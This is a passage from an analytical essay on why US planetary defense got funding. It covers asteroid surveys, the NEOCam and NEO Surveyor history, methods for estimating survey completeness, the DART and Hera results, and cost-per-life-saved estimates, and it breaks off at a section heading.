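Brown and Dawson kept the subject before the House until the Republicans took control in 1995. Chapman saw no notable difference between the parties on asteroids, but Dawson's departure left nobody pushing the issue from the inside. That August NASA sent Congress Shoemaker's plan for a ten-year survey costing about $60 million, but recommended against starting it, citing budget pressures. The House held no hearing on the plan.

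In the meantime, private donors and unpaid work kept much of the search going. The Planetary Society began funding Helin in 1982, two years after it was founded. Davis reports that it also awarded 62 grants to asteroid observers in 19 countries between 1997 and 2021. In 1998, NASA was paying only a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, the University of Arizona's search program, and private donations covered most of the rest. Carolyn Shoemaker worked without a salary because the US Geological Survey's nepotism rules prevented it from hiring her to work with her husband. She had discovered 28 comets when Time's *The Asteroid Patrol* profiled the couple. The Shoemakers said they received nothing from NASA in the year they found the comet that later hit Jupiter.

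These small sums kept experienced observers at work until the government was ready to pay, but they could not buy a spacecraft. The B612 Foundation, which two astronauts and two scientists (one of them Chapman) founded in 2002, tried to raise private money for an infrared space telescope called Sentinel. In 2014 The Space Review described Sentinel as ideal for the job and its reliance on donors as a sign of weakness in government policy. NASA ended its agreement to cooperate on the telescope in 2015 (Cowing, 2015, *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam*), and Sentinel never flew. While the project lasted, it may have made a government telescope look less necessary.

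### Planetary scientists who wanted something else

Most planetary scientists gave the asteroid searches little support, partly because they were competing for limited money. In 1992 NASA invited proposals for better searches and was reported to have $1.5 million available. By the time it awarded the grants in 1993, less than $500,000 was left. Five years later the searches were receiving about $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year, mostly from a planetary astronomy grant program worth about $10 million. Chapman writes that other astronomers competing for those grants widely felt that a hazard search wasn't basic research and didn't belong in the program.

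The same conflict held up the telescope that became NEO Surveyor. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had worked on it since 2005. The telescope, then called NEOCam, went through three rounds of NASA's Discovery competition, according to The Space Review's *One scientist's 15-year (and counting) quest to save Earth from asteroid impacts* (2019). In 2015 it was one of five finalists that each received $3 million for a design study. In January 2017 NASA chose Lucy and Psyche instead, but gave NEOCam more money to develop its infrared detectors. B612 Foundation's *B612 Response to National Science and Technology Council report* noted the loss and welcomed the government's new asteroid strategy as "a good first step".

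Both winners were asteroid missions. Lucy is visiting asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, and Psyche is traveling to one that seems to be rich in metal. The judges were evidently willing to choose asteroid missions if the results would help explain how the planets formed. They didn't think NEOCam was badly designed, either. Mainzer told Dreier (2020) that it had ranked highly in NASA's peer review.

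Applied work of this kind loses because a scientist can learn a great deal from a sample, whereas planetary defense needs something close to a complete census. Suppose a scientist wants to know what share of near-Earth asteroids is very dark. If the sample is random, the standard error of the answer is at most

0.5 ÷ √n

where n is the number of asteroids measured. Astronomers have found about 11,000 objects of 140 meters or more, so the error would already be only about half a percentage point. Measuring twice as many would reduce it to about a third of a point, which hardly matters. But doubling the number of known objects would raise survey completeness from 45% to 90%. The undiscovered share would fall from 55% to 10%, and with it more than four fifths of the risk from unknown objects of that size. (Real surveys aren't random samples, because they miss dark asteroids. NEOCam would have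 corrected this, which gave it real scientific value, but it could have done so long before it finished the census.)

The rules reinforced this disadvantage. NASA chooses planetary missions with the help of the decadal survey, a ten-year science plan written by the National Academies. Until 2022 these plans left out the asteroid hazard, so they gave no priority to a telescope built to reduce it. In 2019 a National Academies committee led by Jay Melosh of Purdue University found "a bias against selection of planetary defense-focused missions" in Discovery. It recommended that such missions stop competing against scientific ones, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Space-Based Infrared Telescope for Planetary Defense Gets Boost from National Academies* (2019).

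One could defend the reviewers, since choosing NEOCam would have meant rejecting another team's mission. The mistake was NASA's decision to make a safety project compete in that kind of contest.

Planetary defense had received its own budget line in fiscal 2018, so NASA could now order a telescope for that purpose and pay for it from that line. In September 2019 NASA's science chief, Thomas Zurbuchen, announced that he would support such a mission. NASA formally retired NEOCam that November and replaced it with NEO Surveyor, a mission "with planetary defense objectives only", according to UCLA's *History and Status* (2024). NEO Surveyor was a directed mission, meaning that NASA assigned it without a competition.

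The new budget line solved the problem of peer review, but planetary defense still had to compete for money within NASA's planetary science budget. In December 2020 NASA postponed deciding whether to continue developing the telescope. In March 2022 it requested only $39.9 million for the following year, less than a quarter of what it had planned, and its deputy administrator, Pam Melroy, said the agency had to set priorities. Congress more than doubled the request. That was still too little, but legislators clearly supported the telescope more than NASA's own managers did.

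Three weeks after that request, the National Academies published the first ten-year plan to cover planetary defense. The plan strongly supported NEO Surveyor, and a leader of the committee that wrote it called the telescope a "scientifically rich mission". *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* notes that NASA had explicitly told the committee to consider planetary defense. Planetary scientists may have grown more sympathetic to the subject since the 1990s, but they had also never been asked to consider it before.

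By then, some of the program's supporters worked inside government. *International Planetary Defense* (Haddaji, 2019), an ethnographic dissertation, describes how a field devoted to finding asteroids became, over 25 years, one whose scientists run national offices and advise space agencies. They could now ask for money more directly than by writing papers and briefing congressional staff, but their requests still needed the approval of NASA managers who had larger missions to protect.

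### Why public support didn't bring money

Planetary defense is popular with Americans. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, six in ten called monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth a top priority for NASA. In a 2019 AP-NORC poll, 68% called monitoring asteroids a priority, compared with 59% for scientific research and exploration, 27% for sending people to Mars and 23% for sending them to the Moon.

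NASA's budget looks almost like the reverse of that list. The agency spends billions of dollars a year on human spaceflight, while planetary defense received less than 1% of its budget in 2021. Human spaceflight employs thousands of people, and their representatives in Congress know it. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that asteroids matter, and very few choose a candidate based on the issue.

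This weakness was especially damaging before 2010. A policy text from the early 1990s, quoted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks*, observed that constituents weren't writing to Washington about relatives killed by asteroids, and that in Congress only the House science committee was interested. The astronomers had a powerful ally in Brown, but his committee didn't control appropriations. After the 2005 Act, NASA didn't ask for money for the new survey, and Congress didn't provide it.

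It isn't certain how wide public support was in those years, because both large polls came after the budget had grown. In an early survey that the psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1993, only 25% of the public had heard of the impact hazard. Respondents mostly accepted what scientists said about it but were cautious about plans to act, especially military ones. The films and news coverage of 1998 must have made far more people aware of the danger, yet spending stayed at a few million dollars a year for another decade. Public approval probably made it easier for officials to agree to spend more when human spaceflight, and later the Applied Physics Laboratory, gave them stronger reasons to do so.

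## Measurable goals and visible results

Planetary defense gives officials results to show for the money. Anyone can look up how many near-Earth objects (NEOs) astronomers have found, and in 2022 telescopes on Earth could check whether a NASA spacecraft had moved an asteroid. Clear results helped keep the program funded, mostly by giving advocates an argument when NASA fell short, but they rarely brought in money without other support.

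### A goal that NASA could fail

A deliverable is a result that outsiders can check, and a good one has a number and a deadline. In 2025, the NASA Office of Inspector General applied much the same standard to the eight goals in NASA's planetary defense plan. It cited "find 90 percent of NEOs 140 meters in diameter or larger by 2020" as an example of an effective goal and "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation" as an example of a weaker one. NASA could claim to have met the second goal by sending one more person to a conference, and a critic could still claim that it had failed, because nobody has said how much cooperation is enough.

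The auditors found little or no way to measure progress on four of the eight goals, including those on detecting asteroids and developing ways to deflect them. NASA officials agreed that many of the goals were ambiguous. Some tasks under these goals began with "continue to", so NASA could complete them by carrying on as before. The 90% target is much more exact because Congress wrote it into law, long before NASA drew up the plan.

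Progress toward the target is also hard to fake. The Minor Planet Center publishes the sightings it receives from observatories around the world, so anyone can count the known objects. But knowing whether NASA has found 90% of the asteroids also requires an estimate of the total, including the ones nobody has seen.

### How to count asteroids that nobody has seen

Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a new catch are marked. Astronomers can do this with asteroids by counting those already in the catalog as marked.

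Suppose a telescope makes a new sweep of the sky and picks up 100 asteroids above a certain size, and 90 of them turn out to be in the catalog already. If the sweep was equally likely to pick up any asteroid, known or unknown, those 100 are a fair sample, and survey completeness is about 90%. The standard error for a sample of 100 is three percentage points. The total population follows from

N ≈ K × n ÷ m

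where K is the number of asteroids in the catalog, n the number the new sweep picked up, and m the number that appear in both. With 900 asteroids in the catalog, the total would be 900 × 100 ÷ 90, or 1,000.

Unfortunately, the sweep isn't equally likely to pick up every asteroid. Bright asteroids that often come near Earth are easy to find, so they are probably in the catalog already, and the new sweep will find them easily too. The matches are then too common, and the estimate of completeness comes out too high. If a known asteroid is k times as likely as an unknown one to turn up in the sweep, the corrected completeness is

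C = r ÷ (r + k × (1 − r))

where r is the share of the sweep that was already in the catalog. With r at 90% and known asteroids twice as easy to see, C is only 82%.

The correction matters for real surveys. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) simulated which asteroids past surveys had found and which ones NEO Surveyor would find. Out of every 100 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters, the model had 38 in the catalog in 2023. It predicted that NEO Surveyor would detect about 77% of these, or 29. The telescope's total would be about 67, so it would also detect about 38 of the 62 unknown ones, or 61%. Without the correction, an astronomer would find 29 of those 67 detections in the old catalog and conclude that it was 43% complete, when the true figure in the model is 38%.

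To make the correction, astronomers have to know how much harder the missing asteroids are to see. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) describes another method, which estimates this directly. Astronomers measure how efficiently a survey detects objects of different brightness and speed, then create an artificial population of asteroids and simulate which ones the survey would have detected. This requires a survey's complete records, so for years astronomers mostly did it one survey at a time, but the 2016 paper covers nine surveys.

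It also covers two less obvious reasons telescopes can miss an asteroid. The first is speed. A fast asteroid's light spreads into a streak during the exposure, which is fainter at any one point than a dot would be. The second is the length of its orbit. An asteroid that takes almost exactly two years to go around the Sun, for example, keeps returning to nearly the same position relative to Earth. If it is hard to observe from there, telescopes can miss it for many years.

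Size matters most in whether a survey finds an asteroid. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) simulated five years of the telescope's survey with every asteroid set to the same diameter, then repeated the simulation with other diameters. The telescope found few of the 50-meter asteroids but more than 90% of those a few hundred meters across. Small asteroids greatly outnumber large ones, so the official percentage mostly depends on objects not much bigger than 140 meters. By the time a survey has found half of the asteroids it is counting, it has usually found much more than half of the really dangerous ones.

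The completeness percentage also changes when the estimated total is revised, even if no one finds an asteroid. Nugent and colleagues infer a total of 22,800, which makes the catalog 46% complete. If the total were 25,000, the same catalog would be 42% complete. An agency could in principle make its progress look better by choosing a low estimate, but several teams using different methods agree on the total to within a few thousand objects, so it could not go much lower without contradicting them.

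### One goal met late, one missed by half

NASA reached its 1-kilometer goal around 2010 or 2011, two or three years late. The date is approximate because the percentage found depends on the estimated total number of objects. By then astronomers had found most of the objects that could cause a worldwide disaster, on a budget that had rarely exceeded $5 million a year. This is probably the program's best result in risk removed per dollar.

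When the deadline for the 140-meter goal passed in 2020, NASA wasn't close.

| Date | Share of 140-meter objects found | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 24% | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2023 | 38% | Grav |
| April 2025 | 45% | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| August 2025 | 46% | Nugent and colleagues, averaging earlier studies |

The rise from 24% to 45% reflects real discoveries, not just a change in the estimated total. Astronomers found 400 to 500 of these objects a year, or roughly 4,800 in ten and a half years. That is about 20% of the population, close to the 21-point increase.

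At 400 discoveries a year, completeness rises by less than two percentage points a year, so it should be about 48% by the end of 2026, not counting discoveries from new telescopes. NASA would reach 90% around 2050 if it kept up this rate, but the last objects will be harder to find than the earlier ones. NASA therefore could not have met the 2020 deadline without different telescopes.

One of them, the Rubin Observatory, has begun its long survey of the sky and should discover millions of asteroids, including many near Earth, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. Astronomers built Rubin for many purposes besides planetary defense. *Modeling the Performance of the LSST in Surveying the Near-Earth Object Population* (2016) simulated its survey and found that Rubin alone would detect 63% of the 140-meter objects in ten years. The share falls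 to 59% if the software needs four sightings instead of two to identify a moving dot as an asteroid. The paper also predicted that other surveys would have found about 43% by the time Rubin started. That was close to what happened, which is some reason to trust its forecast for Rubin, though only the first years of real data can confirm it.

NEO Surveyor must find at least two thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years, and NASA hopes to reach 90% in 12. These targets differ slightly from the one in the Act because astronomers call an asteroid potentially hazardous only if it is large enough and its orbit comes within about 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's. That definition excludes many of the objects the Act covers. Potentially hazardous asteroids are also a little easier to find. In the 2024 simulations, the share of asteroids the telescope found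 was generally a few percentage points higher for those with orbits that close to Earth's.

The narrower target makes sense because an asteroid that never comes near Earth's orbit can't hit Earth unless its path changes a lot. But only the five-year figure is a requirement, while the 90% that Congress ordered is a goal for NASA.

After five years, the whole catalog should be more than two thirds complete, because other telescopes have already found some objects that NEO Surveyor will miss. In Grav's model, these objects add about nine percentage points, for a total of 76%. That forecast started from the 2023 catalog and left out Rubin, so the real figure could well be higher.

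### How NASA tested a deflection

The survey's percentage rises slowly over decades, but DART produced its main result in a few weeks. NASA wanted to know how much ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft would change its orbit. The main difficulty was measuring the effect, because a spacecraft weighs almost nothing compared with an asteroid, and a slight change in a single asteroid's path around the Sun would take years to detect.

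NASA got around this by choosing a pair of asteroids. Dimorphos, about 151 meters wide, circles the 730-meter Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. As BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) explains, astronomers could look for a change in Dimorphos's tight orbit around Didymos. From Earth the pair looks like a single point of light, which dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes in front of the other. Astronomers used the timing of these dips to work out the orbital period, which was 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact.

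DART hit Dimorphos nearly head-on at 6.14 kilometers per second on September 26, 2022. The impact slowed the asteroid, which moved it into a closer orbit and shortened the time it took to complete each orbit. *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater* (Starr, 2026) reports that NASA's minimum for success was a reduction of 73 seconds. The actual reduction was about 33 minutes, or 27 times the minimum.

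Using a pair of asteroids made even a small change in orbit easy to detect, because the effect adds up with each lap. The impact shortened each lap by 33 minutes, so Dimorphos was a full lap ahead of its old schedule after about ten days. If the impact had shortened each lap by only the 73-second minimum, Dimorphos would still have been more than an hour ahead after a month.

The 73-second threshold was low, though. Even if flying debris had multiplied the spacecraft's push fivefold, the spacecraft alone would have shortened the orbit by more than six minutes. Almost any direct hit would have met the threshold, and the hard part was hitting a small asteroid at 22,000 kilometers per hour. NASA was probably wise to set the threshold low, because a large result could still surprise everyone, and a mission that promises 30 minutes and delivers 20 looks like a failure even if it has proved that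 deflection works.

### Why the debris pushed harder than the spacecraft

When DART struck, it threw rock and dust back into space, roughly toward where it had come from. The asteroid recoiled the other way, as a gun does when it fires. Scientists measure this with the momentum-enhancement factor, β:

β = momentum the asteroid gained ÷ momentum the spacecraft brought

If no debris escapes, β is 1. If the debris carries away as much momentum as the spacecraft brought, β is 2, because the recoil pushes the asteroid as hard as the collision did. According to *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026), β was greater than 2 for DART, so the recoil moved Dimorphos more than the collision did. Without the recoil, the orbital period would have shortened by less than 17 minutes.

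*DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) writes out the full balance:

M × Δv = m × U − p

Here M is the mass of Dimorphos, Δv is the change in its velocity, m and U are the spacecraft's mass and velocity, and p is the total momentum of the escaping debris. Velocities and momenta have directions, and p points backward, so subtracting it makes the push larger.

Telescopes measured Δv, and NASA's engineers knew m and U. But nobody had measured M, because an asteroid's light doesn't reveal its mass. Scientists had to estimate it by assuming a density. If Dimorphos is 20% heavier than they assumed, β is also 20% higher. The 2026 paper instead works out p from observations of the debris and uses it to calculate the mass. A spacecraft that can measure the mass from close by will therefore test both the value of β and this method of calculating the mass.

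Some of the momentum also went in unexpected directions. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) found that the boulders thrown out by the impact carried 96% of their momentum southward, across the direction in which Dimorphos was traveling. This probably tilted the orbit, so Dimorphos now swings almost 20 meters above and below the plane of Didymos's equator. The tilt is too small to see from Earth, and the estimate assumes that the orbit was circular and level before the impact. If the estimate is right, debris can push an asteroid sideways as well as backward, and anyone planning a real deflection will have to allow for that.

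The impact also slightly changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. Only debris that escaped from both asteroids could add to this change, so this change has a separate enhancement factor. Protecting Earth depends on changing an asteroid's orbit around the Sun, but the change here was far too small to serve as the main measurement.

### What Hera found

The impact destroyed DART, and the small Italian spacecraft that flew with it couldn't photograph the surface through the debris. For four years, scientists knew how much the orbit had changed but not what had happened to the asteroid. Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a collection of rocks held together by its own weak gravity, and nobody could be sure how it would respond. Starr notes that simulations published in 2024 suggested the impact might have reshaped the whole asteroid without leaving a distinct crater.

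Hera reached Didymos and Dimorphos in late 2026 and sent back its first results in November. According to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), the impact left a crater as wide as Dimorphos and flattened the whole side that was hit. Elsewhere, the boulders look the same as in the pictures DART took on its way in. Simulations had correctly predicted that the asteroid would change shape, but had wrongly suggested there might be no crater. Astronomers thought Dimorphos always kept the same face toward Didymos before the impact, but it is now tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few meters across are circling the two asteroids, which surprised the Hera team and will complicate its plans to fly the spacecraft closer.

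The most useful measurements are still to come. Hera should move closer to Dimorphos in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, according to Greenwood in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. Juventas will use radar to look inside Dimorphos, and Milani will study the surface and the dust. These measurements, together with the mass of Dimorphos, should show why the debris pushed the asteroid so strongly.

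### What one impact doesn't prove

DART proved that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and measurably move it, but not that NASA could stop an asteroid on its way to Earth.

Dimorphos is about 1.2 kilometers from Didymos and circles it at only about 17 centimeters per second. DART shortened its orbit by 33 minutes, which means it changed this speed by about 1.5%, or less than 3 millimeters per second. The same push would move a lone asteroid of the same mass about 850 kilometers off its old path in ten years, or roughly an eighth of Earth's radius, not counting the change in its orbital period. An asteroid twice as wide has roughly eight times the mass, so the same push would move it only about 100 kilometers. DART therefore convincingly demonstrated deflection for small asteroids found decades ahead. For larger ones, or those found late, NASA would need a much heavier spacecraft or several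 spacecraft.

A heavier spacecraft could break an asteroid apart and send several large pieces toward Earth instead of one. Michael Küppers, ESA's project scientist for Hera, told Astronomy Now (*Hera closes in on the asteroid DART impacted*, 2026) that "something a bit heavier or faster than DART may have destroyed the asteroid". He said this before ESA released the crater images. To a non-specialist, the undisturbed boulders on the rest of the surface suggest that Dimorphos wasn't close to breaking up, but a crater across its entire width isn't very reassuring. Hera's measurements of the interior should help settle the question.

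The high value of β may also be specific to Dimorphos, since the amount of debris depends on the target's gravity and on how firmly its material holds together. Another asteroid might throw out less. A cautious planner would assume that β is 1, which would more than halve the expected push from the same spacecraft. With tests on several kinds of asteroid, engineers could plan less cautiously, but NASA has only one result.

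### Do results bring money?

A precise goal was neither necessary nor sufficient for funding planetary defense. The 140-meter target was numerical, had a deadline and was set in law, yet it brought almost no new money for five years. DART was funded even though Congress had set no target for moving an asteroid.

The target became more useful when NASA missed it. In September 2020, with the deadline a few months away, the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey. NASA agreed and later committed to building NEO Surveyor. In 2022 Congress told the agency to give the telescope priority and to report every year until it had found 90% of the objects. Advocates could show that NASA was 45 percentage points short of its target, which they couldn't have done with a vaguer goal such as international cooperation.

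This pressure had a limited effect. NASA had already backed the telescope a year before the 2020 audit, and within months of the 2022 law the project was short of money again. Officials faced no obvious consequences for missing the deadline. The missed target didn't bring funding on time, but it gave legislators and auditors a reason to keep asking about the survey, which probably made the telescope harder to abandon.

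Success has brought even less. DART did far better than NASA had promised, in front of a worldwide audience, but in 2025 the agency still had no new planetary defense mission planned after NEO Surveyor. Hera wasn't a reward for DART's success, because European ministers approved it three years before the impact. That success may have helped Ramses, but the coming flyby of Apophis was a stronger reason for the mission.

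Slow progress toward a percentage target seems to do more to keep a program going than a spectacular success, partly because a demonstration is finished once it works. An official can reasonably say that NASA has now shown it can deflect an asteroid and turn to something else, even though one test on one rubble-pile asteroid leaves most of the practical questions open. A survey that is 48% complete is obviously unfinished, and its supporters can point to the gap every year.

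But a survey can be finished too. When NASA met its 1-kilometer goal, perhaps a hundred asteroids that large were left to find. Without another goal, officials could reasonably have argued that the job was done. Searching for the last few costs more per discovery, and once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. By then, however, the 140-meter goal was already law, and the National Research Council based its 2010 case for more money on it.

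The same question will come up again if NEO Surveyor succeeds. The obvious next goal is to find objects of 30 to 50 meters, as the Council recommended. The 2005 Act sets no target for these objects, and NEO Surveyor will find only a small share of them. They are much fainter and far more numerous than the 140-meter objects, and each can do much less damage. Supporters can propose another percentage and deadline, but they will have a weaker case that meeting them is worth the cost.

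## What low cost explains

Low cost is an obvious explanation for how planetary defense got money without a disaster, but "low cost" can mean three things. It can mean that the bill is so small an agency hardly notices it, that the program costs little for the number of lives it is likely to save, or, in politics, that no powerful group loses by it.

The search for asteroids was cheap. For five years after the 2005 Act, according to Dreier, NASA spent less on it than on travel for its headquarters staff. The National Research Council described the costs of everything except advanced deflection systems as "almost vanishingly small" beside the rest of the federal budget. The search also met little political opposition outside NASA, since no industry makes money from undiscovered asteroids. It was harder to support within NASA, where it had to share a budget with other planetary science.

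Whether the search was also cheap for the lives at stake takes some arithmetic.

### The price of a life saved

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimated what the search for asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometers had cost for each life it could expect to save. The formula is

cost per life saved = C ÷ (P × D × A)

where C is the cost of the search, P the chance that such an asteroid hits Earth in the next century, D the number of people it would kill, and A the chance that finding it in advance would prevent those deaths. P has to be the chance as it looked before anyone searched, since nobody knew then what the search would find.

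Newberry set P at 1 in 5,000 and D at 1.9 billion, a quarter of the world's average population over the century, which gives 380,000 expected deaths. With A at 5%, early detection saves 19,000 lives on average, so a $600 million search costs about $31,600 per life saved. That is far below the $9 million or so at which governments often value a life, but the most effective charities save a life for about $3,500.

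The $600 million figure is too high for this purpose because it includes DART and years of searching for smaller asteroids. Newberry gives an earlier estimate of $70 million, from around the time NASA met its 1-kilometer goal. With that estimate, the cost falls to $3,700 per life, about the same as for the best charities.

The least well-supported number is A, which Newberry calls a placeholder. DART provides little support for it. A 1-kilometer asteroid has nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same push would move it only about 3 kilometers in ten years. But A also covers everything else people could do with decades of notice, from using nuclear explosives to storing food, and 5% seems low for all of that.

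The Council's estimate of deaths is much lower than Newberry's. The Council assumed that a 1.5-kilometer asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity, and that the share would rise with size until a 10-kilometer asteroid killed everyone. It estimated an average of more than 1,000 deaths a year before the search, and 91 a year by 2010, when astronomers had found about 85% of the objects over a kilometer. These averages cover many thousands of years, and asteroids kill nobody in nearly all of them. The Council listed asteroids between shark attacks, which kill three to seven people a year, and earthquakes, which kill 36,000.

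The table below combines these figures, with A at 5% in every row. The last row is for NEO Surveyor, which will mostly discover asteroids smaller than a kilometer. Those asteroids accounted for about half of the Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year, or roughly 4,500 deaths in a century.

| Search | Cost | Expected deaths in a century | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-kilometer objects, Newberry's main figures | $600 million | 380,000 | $31,600 |
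| 1-kilometer objects, earlier cost estimate | $70 million | 380,000 | $3,700 |
| 1-kilometer objects, the Council's deaths | $600 million | 90,000 | $133,000 |
| Smaller objects, NEO Surveyor | $1.6 billion | 4,500 | $7.1 million |

For NEO Surveyor, 5% is probably too pessimistic. DART moved an asteroid about the size the telescope is looking for, and at 50%, the cost would be about $710,000 per life. But the table assumes the telescope will find every dangerous object under a kilometer, which it can't do. The telescope still looks worth building by the government's standard, but it is much worse value than the first search.

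Mark Boslough, who served on one of the Council's panels, thought that even the estimate of 91 deaths a year was too high. In *Minority Opinion* (2010), he wrote that the best estimate of the size needed for a global catastrophe was 3 kilometers, and that astronomers had already found all the near-Earth objects that large, except long-period comets. If he is right, the first search was worth less than it seemed. Going by the Council's impact rates, objects over 3 kilometers hit Earth about a thirteenth as often as objects over 1 kilometer, which would raise Newberry's $31,600 to about $400,000, still far below $9 million. His objection hardly affects NEO Surveyor, whose value lies in finding asteroids too small to cause a global catastrophe.

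### Counting people who don't exist yet

These sums count only the people alive when the asteroid hits. An impact that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations, and Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, included them. Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, reports the main figures. Matheny imagined a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids large enough to cause extinction. He put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 1 in a million and the population at 10 billion. He also assumed that the system would work half the time, according to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the system saves on average

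0.5 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10 billion × 1,000 = 5 million

years of life, at $4,000 each. US health programs commonly value a year of life at $100,000, so this is a very good price. If humanity would last a million years, the price falls to $4.

If we don't count future generations, the same system is a borderline case. If an impact would take 40 years of life from each of 10 billion people, the system saves only 200,000 years of life on average, at $100,000 each, which is at the limit.

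Newberry's version is even more sensitive to assumptions about the future. It covers asteroids of 10 kilometers or more, with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of an impact per century and a 1% chance that an impact causes extinction. If humanity stays on Earth and about 100 trillion people are still to be born, the search cost $18,000 per life. That isn't much better than the $31,600 for present people, because such large impacts are rare. But if humanity spreads through the Solar System, each dollar saved around 500 million future lives. The two answers differ by a factor of about ten trillion because of a guess about space settlement, so the calculation is little help in setting a budget.

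Some economists and philosophers also doubt that future generations make preventing extinction a special case. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a catastrophe killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because only the first ends all later generations. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that in standard population models this doesn't make preventing extinction uniquely cost-effective, because other measures also affect how many people will live. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a summary of their work, gives the example of malaria bed nets, which save people who can have descendants too.

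Concern for future generations probably did little to increase NASA's planetary defense budget. The largest sums have gone to a telescope for finding 140-meter asteroids and a test on an asteroid of about that size, and an asteroid that small could not cause human extinction.

### How a search lowers the risk

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known figures for the remaining danger in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He puts the chance that an asteroid of 1 to 10 kilometers hits Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only about 1 in 120,000 in the next one. The chance is lower only because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and none of them will hit Earth in the next century. The undiscovered 5% carry about a twentieth of the original risk. For asteroids above 10 kilometers, the chance falls from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million.

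The Council compared a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street. Looking doesn't move the cars, but it tells a person whether it is safe to cross. The search for large asteroids found none headed for Earth, so it hasn't saved anyone from an impact. It was valuable because governments learned they could put off building a defense against large asteroids.

The same reasoning lowers a well-known estimate of what protection is worth. The British astronomer Martin Rees once suggested that the world should spend $1 billion a year on reducing asteroid risk. Boslough (2019) explains that this figure assumes an impact every few million years that kills a billion people. The loss is calculated by valuing each life at several million dollars and adding a decade of the world's economic output for recovery. But astronomers have already found nearly all the asteroids that could cause such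 an impact. If 5% of the risk is left, the same calculation gives about $50 million a year.

The philosopher Joel Marks thinks people take too much comfort from such figures. He argues that a survey reduces ignorance but doesn't stop an object that is on its way. If astronomers discovered an object heading for Earth, the calculated chance of an impact could go from tiny one day to 100% the next, although nothing about the object had changed. Only a working defense could then prevent the impact.

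Marks is especially worried about long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. Astronomers might not see one as large as the dinosaur-killing object until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building and testing a spacecraft to stop it would take far longer, and only nuclear explosives would be powerful enough. He therefore wants these explosives ready to launch.

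He is right that finding an asteroid is different from stopping it, and even Newberry's report treats them as the same at one point. It estimates that spending $1.2 billion to track the remaining large asteroids would save lives at about $75,000 each, which assumes that finding an asteroid always prevents the deaths it would cause. With the report's own 5% chance of preventing those deaths, the cost is $1.5 million per life. A similar estimate for extinction, just under $1,800 per life, leaves out both that 5% and the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction. Including them raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life.

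The remaining risk does deserve some spending. The Council thought that comets made up less than 1% of the danger before the searches began, but might make up most of what remains once the 140-meter survey is complete. Newberry, citing Ord, thinks comets are plausibly about as dangerous as the undiscovered large asteroids, with a 1 in 120,000 chance of a catastrophe per century. If a catastrophe killed 1.9 billion people, the expected toll from each would be about 16,000 deaths per century. At $9 million per life, preventing all the comet deaths would be worth about $1.4 billion a year, several times NASA's current spending on planetary defense. However, no system would stop every comet. And if Congress counted only American lives, about 4% of the total, the figure would be nearer $60 million.

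Even if a trillion dollars stopped every large asteroid and comet for a century, it would cost more than $30 million per life on these numbers. Only the benefit to future generations could justify that price, though Marks asks whether anyone could seriously object to spending so much. Governments have to choose among rare disasters by how often they happen and how much harm they do. Marks argues that precautions are urgent because nobody knows when the next huge impact will come, but that is true of every rare disaster. Keeping nuclear missiles ready would also be dangerous, as he accepts. If they raised the chance of an equally deadly war by more than 1 in 120,000 per century, they would do more harm than good.

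### Cheap and neglected

Low cost was not enough to bring in money. Soon after 1998, the search cost about $4 million a year, and each dollar removed far more risk than it does now because most of the large asteroids were still undiscovered. Yet the budget stayed flat for more than a decade. It rose after astronomers had found most of those asteroids, and the new money went to work that costs much more per life saved. Officials who cared mainly about value for money would more likely have raised the budget early and held it flat later.

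A program costing $4 million is easy to afford, but it is also easy to ignore because it employs few people and few legislators hear from them. In 2010, the Council warned that the public might not support even such small costs without "a clear and present threat".

Low cost doesn't explain why anyone asked for the funding increases, but it removed an obstacle once somebody had another reason to want the work. If a useful survey had cost $1 billion a year, a tentative plan to send astronauts to an asteroid would hardly have been reason enough to pay for it.

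It is harder to tell whether low cost protected the program from cuts. The base program's small size may have helped it keep its budget since 2014, but small programs often lose funding too. In the early 1990s, NASA's modest fund for better searches shrank by about two thirds before the agency awarded the grants, though the cut must have saved little. NEO Surveyor also became safer from cuts even as its cost rose.

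### Why volcanoes get less

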